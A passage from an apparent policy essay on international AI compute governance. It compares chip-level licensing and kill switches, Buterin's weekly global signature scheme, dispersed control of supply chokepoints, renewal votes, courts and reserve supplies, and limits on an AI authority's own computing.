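If members abolish the authority and no one signs renewals any more, every chip on a renewal licence stops once its budget runs out. That would be ruinous, so members would put up with a great deal from the authority to avoid abolishing it. Chips subject only to revocation orders would keep running, so members could abolish the authority without disruption, but the AI race could resume the same day.

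Researchers have not settled on either kill switches or offline licensing. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include kill switches and three include offline licensing, with one including both. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) chooses licences that expire, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

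Petrie's design would put thousands of small circuits in each chip, and each circuit would block part of the chip's work unless it had recently received a valid licence. The manufacturer would wire the public half of the signing key permanently into these circuits. If someone destroyed every copy of the secret half, the chips would never work again, so Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several countries. A chip would also lose any licensed use it had left whenever it lost power. After abolition, a power cut could therefore stop a hospital's computers well before their licences would have expired.

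One compromise is to issue long licences. If they lasted a year, members would have up to a year after abolition to set up a new body. But a defector that had just renewed its licences would also have a year, enough time for 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilization to perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

Keeping licences short and naming a successor in advance would be safer. The successor could start signing licences the week the authority closed. With Petrie's circuits, members would have to choose the successor before the manufacturer made the chips, or persuade the old authority to hand over its keys. If chips accepted software updates, members could add a successor later, but the current key-holders would have to approve the update, and some might prefer to stay in their role. A successor's key is also dangerous before anyone needs it, because whoever holds it could secretly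 renew a defector's licences.

*International Security Applications* suggests a different compromise, in which rules expire after perhaps three months and any change needs every approving government's signature, but a majority can extend the existing rules. Without the majority provision, a government that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips could disable everyone else's chips by refusing to sign. But if only three governments approve the rules, two can threaten the third. Requiring only one signature for an extension would let a government approve stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres.

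Chips could also fall back to a restricted mode when their permission expires, instead of stopping. In the paper's version, small clusters with slow connections could still run anything, and larger ones could still run models that an authority had once approved. The paper compares this to a bill of rights. Abolishing the authority would leave hospitals running without allowing large training runs. A defector whose permission lapsed would lose only its ability to train large models.

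On paper this is the best of the compromises, but it would be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware. The allowance for small clusters would also permit more capable training as methods improved. If those methods became three times as efficient each year, after five years 16 H100s could do what about 3,900 can do today. Members could not withdraw the allowance without giving up the protection it was meant to provide.

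### One signature for every chip

In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* that industrial AI hardware should run only if three major international bodies signed a message every week. At least one of them would have no military ties. The proposal was meant to make it possible to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if AI became dangerous, while preventing an authority from singling anyone out.

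The signatures would be the same for every device. Unlike an ordinary licence, which is tied to one chip, they would in effect be tied only to the week, so every chip in the world could use them once the bodies had published them. Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"* quotes Buterin calling the arrangement "all-or-nothing". The bodies could not cut off one government for criticising them, or sell exemptions to their friends. They would also find it hard to exempt armed forces, which safety laws usually exempt and which Buterin thinks are the most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligent AI.

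For the same reason, the bodies couldn't punish one defector without stopping everyone else's chips too. If a state with 100,000 of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips broke an agreement, they would have to stop about 200 other chips for each of the defector's. They would probably do that only if they thought a disaster was close, and a defector could count on their reluctance.

The scheme also leaves a danger of blackmail, because all three bodies have to sign and any one of them could threaten to stop the world's AI hardware by refusing. If members abolished the bodies without replacing them, the hardware would stop within about a week. A successor would at least have an easy job, since it would have to sign one message a week instead of millions.

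A critic objected that a pause on this scale would need military enforcement. According to Coinlive, Buterin replied that governments would make the important decision before the dangerous period, when they built the limit into the hardware. A defector would then need months to prepare new hardware. This is a good answer for a country without chip factories, but China already makes its own AI chips. If those lacked the lock, they would keep running while everyone else's stopped. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* reports that Buterin repeated the proposal in December 2025, in response to Senator Bernie Sanders' call for a moratorium on data centres.

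Licensing chips in batches is a middle course between a licence for each chip and one signature for them all. Petrie recommends separate keys for different batches, to limit the damage if someone steals a key. If each country's chips formed a separate batch, key-holders could stop a defector's chips without stopping the rest of the world's. They could still bully a whole country, but they couldn't single out a company or university within it. Smuggling would weaken the scheme, because a chip sold to Malaysia and smuggled to a defector would keep running for as long as Malaysia's chips did.

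### Chokepoints in different hands

None of these locks is close to general use. Ansari cites an estimate that metering built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely for at least five years on rules about who controls the supply.

The most direct safeguard is to leave each chokepoint under a different state's control. O'Keefe's proposal does this, and members might later add procedures to restrain the more powerful among them. If the members abolished the central organisation, existing chips would keep running and the Netherlands would still control ASML. *International Security Applications* suggests going further by spreading chip production so that no single state or bloc could make chips without the others.

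Custody can be dispersed among only a few holders. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Dispersed custody therefore protects members from the authority but leaves them exposed to a few supplier states, any of which could veto a cut-off or impose its own. More suppliers would reduce that danger but also give a defector more places to buy.

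Members could also spread out control over the locks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that governments could use such hardware to deny computing to political opponents. It proposes open standards and a limited period of exclusive rights, as with drug patents. Other manufacturers could then make compatible locks, which would keep one company from controlling the hardware but wouldn't change who holds the signing keys.

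The Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946 would have spread an international agency's nuclear plants among countries so that no country gained much by seizing the plants on its own soil, because its rivals would have had comparable ones on theirs. This would also have given members some protection from the agency, because host countries could have taken their plants back and nobody would have ended up with all of them.

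The plan's weakness was that the balance did not yet exist. In 1946 all the large plants were in the United States, and the Soviet Union would have had to accept international control while it waited for others to be built. An AI agreement would start from a similar position, because the United States hosts most of the world's AI computing. Either the United States would have to give up part of its lead, or other countries would have to trust it while they caught up.

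A balance of chips among blocs prevents any one bloc from gaining an advantage, but it does not prevent a bloc from breaking the agreement. Suppose four blocs each hosted 5 million H100-equivalents. A bloc that seized the chips it hosted could in theory complete a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about six days. The other three would together have three times as many chips, but these would help them only if they were willing to join the race.

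### Expiry dates and renewal votes

If an authority's mandate expires every five years, its supporters have to gather enough votes to keep it, rather than its opponents having to gather enough to close it, as they would if it had no end date. A scheduled secret ballot also makes it less risky to oppose the authority, because no country has to openly oppose it first and wait to see whether others join.

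Members can vote to remove a time limit, however. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, after which its members had to choose whether to extend it for fixed periods or indefinitely. In 1995 they made it permanent. That was probably good for non-proliferation, but countries without nuclear weapons gave up a regular chance to demand that the nuclear powers disarm. An AI authority that had behaved well for its first term might win a permanent mandate in the same way.

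The rule for a deadlock matters as much as the expiry date. The United Nations embargo on Iraq had no expiry date, so lifting it required a Security Council vote that either the United States or Britain could veto, and most of it lasted from 1990 until 2003. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if a party complained of a serious breach, suspended sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. The sanctions formally returned that September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

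If an AI authority expires unless its members renew it, they can't get stuck with a bad authority because they deadlock, but a deadlock can also end a good one. If renewal must be unanimous, any one country can end the agreement, and a government that plans to defect knows years ahead when enforcement might collapse. Requiring only a qualified majority makes a collapse less likely, though outvoted members may leave.

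Renewal votes also give members little real choice if their chips depend on the authority's signature. The successor or fallback mode therefore has to be ready before the first vote.

### Courts and reserve supplies

Some members will need protection between votes. An independent court could order the authority to restore a country's supply if the evidence against that country was poor. The case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, shows that such a court is valuable but can be slow. A UN Security Council committee put Kadi on a terrorism sanctions list in 2001. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the EU's measures against him because he had had no chance to answer the evidence. The EU put him back on its list within months, and he came off the UN list only in 2012.

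A company without computing could go bankrupt long before then, so an AI court would need deadlines of days or weeks. It would also need someone to carry out its orders. If chips needed renewed licences to keep running, members could give the court its own key, so that its signature alone would keep a chip running while it heard the case. But a defector could use that time to finish a training run, unless the court's licences only let chips run existing models.

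Governments can also disable a court they dislike. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case. The United States thought the body had exceeded its powers and blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 too few members remained. Governments in an AI agreement could make this harder by letting judges stay in office until they are replaced.

Since 2019, the International Atomic Energy Agency has owned a store of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan as insurance against supply cutoffs. It can hold up to 90 tonnes, enough to fill one large power reactor. A country that can't get fuel because of a political dispute can buy uranium from it at the market price without having to win a case. The country must accept full inspections, and the agency must have found that the country has not diverted nuclear material.

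The nuclear fuel bank gives countries less reason to build enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs. An AI agreement faces the same problem with new chip factories. A reserve of chips might reassure members without giving them factories, though it would need regular restocking as its chips went out of date.

Insurance against losing renewal licences would be harder to arrange. In Petrie's design, nobody can store signed licences, because each one must match a random number that the chip has just generated. The reserve would instead have to hold a key that can sign new licences, which a thief or a friend of the defector could misuse.

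The fuel bank could also fail when a country needs it most. Other governments sit on the agency's board and can keep a question about a country's inspections open, and the country can't buy from the bank until they close it. The uranium also has to cross Russia or China to reach most customers. An AI reserve would offer little protection from the authority if the authority ran it, so members would do better to put the reserve under separate management in several countries.

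### Limits on the authority's own computing

An authority that can switch off other people's chips needs strict limits on its own use of chips. Its charter could bar it from using the computing it supervises for anything except inspection, and from owning a cluster larger than members may keep unmonitored. To keep inspections small, it could check only finished models. *International Security Applications* points out that this would take far fewer secure chips than verifying whole training runs.

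Hardware could support the rule. Members could sign the licences for the authority's chips, so that the authority couldn't renew its own. Under Buterin's scheme, a shutdown would stop the authority's cluster along with everyone else's, so the authority could not gain power by shutting down the rest of the world.

The rule would become harder to keep as AI improved. Baruch argued that an atomic agency needed the best knowledge to detect cheating, and inspectors of AI could argue just as reasonably that they need powerful AI to recognise a disguised training run. Members could lend the inspectors a model for particular inspections and run it on hardware the members control, but each loan would make the next exception easier to justify.

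An authority could also get around the ban without owning chips, by granting a company an exemption in exchange for the use of its model. To prevent this, the ban would have to cover computing that others provide, and outsiders would have to check the authority's exemptions and contracts. Inspectors from countries without a seat on its governing council would be the most independent of the powers that run it, but those countries would also have the most to fear from angering it.
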